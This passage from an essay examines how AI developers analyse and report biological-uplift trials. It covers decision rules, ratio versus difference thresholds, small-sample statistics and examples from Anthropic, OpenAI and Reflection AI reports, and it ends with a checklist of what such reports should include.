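This may have affected Anthropic's comparison between models. In an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4, people had two days instead of four, and the ratio was 1.82. From that trial to the later one, the implied gain rose by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33, while the ratio rose by only 8%. The extra time could explain part of the larger gain, but the change would have looked much bigger under a rule based on differences than under one based on ratios.

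The condition on critical failures uses only results from the model arm, so it has the same limitation as Amazon's expert-level rule. Anthropic considers both conditions highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. It warned that it might change them. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next risk threshold, but called the case for this "less clear" than it would like.

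According to Anterola and colleagues, a later version of Anthropic's safety policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it calls for a compelling argument that the risk has not risen significantly. This avoids treating 1.97 and 2.01 as opposite results, and avoids relying on a fixed limit that can go out of date quickly when models improve every few months. But it lets a company decide what counts as compelling after it has seen the results. A rule set in advance can also handle near misses, for example by requiring a larger repeat study whenever the interval includes the limit.

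### Results published without a rule

OpenAI reported its later test of GPT-4o without stating a decision rule. The text of the *GPT-4o System Card* refers readers to a chart for the pass rates instead of giving figures, and it doesn't state the cutoff, the number of people or any statistical test. OpenAI's safety group rated the biological risk as low. In an online discussion of the card, a commenter concluded from the chart that the model "clearly boosts users" and noted that OpenAI doesn't say so. Both OpenAI and the commenter could be right, since a visible gap can be too small to matter. Readers can't check, because OpenAI didn't say how large a gap would have changed the rating.

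OpenAI did better elsewhere in the same document, where it preregistered thresholds for how well GPT-4o could change people's political opinions. GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive than human writing overall, but they were more persuasive in three of 12 cases, and the text version marginally crossed into medium risk. OpenAI reported the medium rating, as its thresholds required.

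Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows that small trials are still run without a stated limit. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan. Ten used Beam, the company's first openly downloadable model, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. A specialist scored the plans on 14 weighted pass-or-fail items and gave extra credit for how far each plan got through the stages in order.

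The Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4, but both medians were zero because eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Different rules lead to very different conclusions about these 20 scores. The ratio of the means is 16.5, far above a limit of 2, but leaving out the person who scored 56 lowers it to about 2.8. A t-test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.15. By the Mann-Whitney count, Kimi users win only 56 of the 100 pairs. Without a rule set in advance, someone could pick any of these as the result.

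Reflection AI mainly wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people can already download. Comparing Beam with one of those models makes sense for that question. But the company also concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", and the trial lacked the no-AI arm needed to support this.

The scores partly support the claim for Beam. Scores can't go below zero, so people without AI could have averaged at most 0.4 points less than the Beam users. The support is weaker for Kimi K3, because one of its ten users scored more than halfway up what seems to be a 100-point scale. That result is compatible with a true rate of high scores of up to about 39%. Even for Beam, having no high scores among ten users is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

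### Whether uplift studies should test anything

The December 2025 laboratory study that rejected formal hypothesis testing suggests instead that researchers should describe what the model changed and leave out p-values.

This is good advice for a study of that size, which Amazon's comparison of earlier studies lists as five people in each arm. With so few people, Fisher's exact test is significant at 0.05 only if the numbers who pass differ by at least four, for example four against none or five against one. Researchers will learn more from watching the ten people closely than from a test that can detect only a difference that large.

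But a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and describing the results isn't enough to settle that. Researchers running a descriptive study can also commit to a decision rule. Before a pilot begins, they could state that they will run a full trial if at least two of the five people with the model get past a stage where everyone else fails. This rule needs no p-value, and setting it in advance makes the result harder to explain away.

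*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* keeps p-values, but recommends reporting exact values with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and calling the evidence "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or non-significant. These labels describe the evidence better than a yes or no, but they don't replace a decision rule, because someone must still decide whether suggestive evidence is enough to delay a release.

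### What to report

The guidelines include a template for stating a result, with blanks for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect and its interval, the comparison and the study period. Filled in for OpenAI's experts, it would read roughly as follows: among 50 biologists with doctorates, access to a research version of GPT-4 raised average accuracy on five written tasks by 0.88 points, compared with the internet alone, in one session of up to five hours. OpenAI's text includes everything needed to fill in the template except the confidence interval.

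McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for benchmarks, but most of its questions apply equally well to uplift studies. They ask developers to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. They also ask what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance. Two further questions are how long the people interpreting the results had before the release and whether they disagreed. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing a statement from that body in the report.

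Sharing the scores matters as much as describing the analysis. The trial guidelines cite research in the social and behavioral sciences in which other analysts reanalyzed published data. These analysts reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but closely matched its estimate only 34% of the time. A table of scores by person and task contains no part of any plan, so a developer can usually publish it safely.

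A report on a study of this kind should include:

- the decision rule, its date and where readers can find the original;
- any later changes to it, and whether the analysts were still blinded when they made them;
- the number of people assigned to each arm and the number analysed;
- the main result, with its exact p-value and confidence interval;
- the smallest gain that matters, the reason for it and whether the interval rules it out;
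- the number of tests in each correction, with p-values before and after;
- the number of plans at each score, by task and arm;
- how often graders who scored separately disagreed;
- what the developer did because of the result, and the size and result of any retest.
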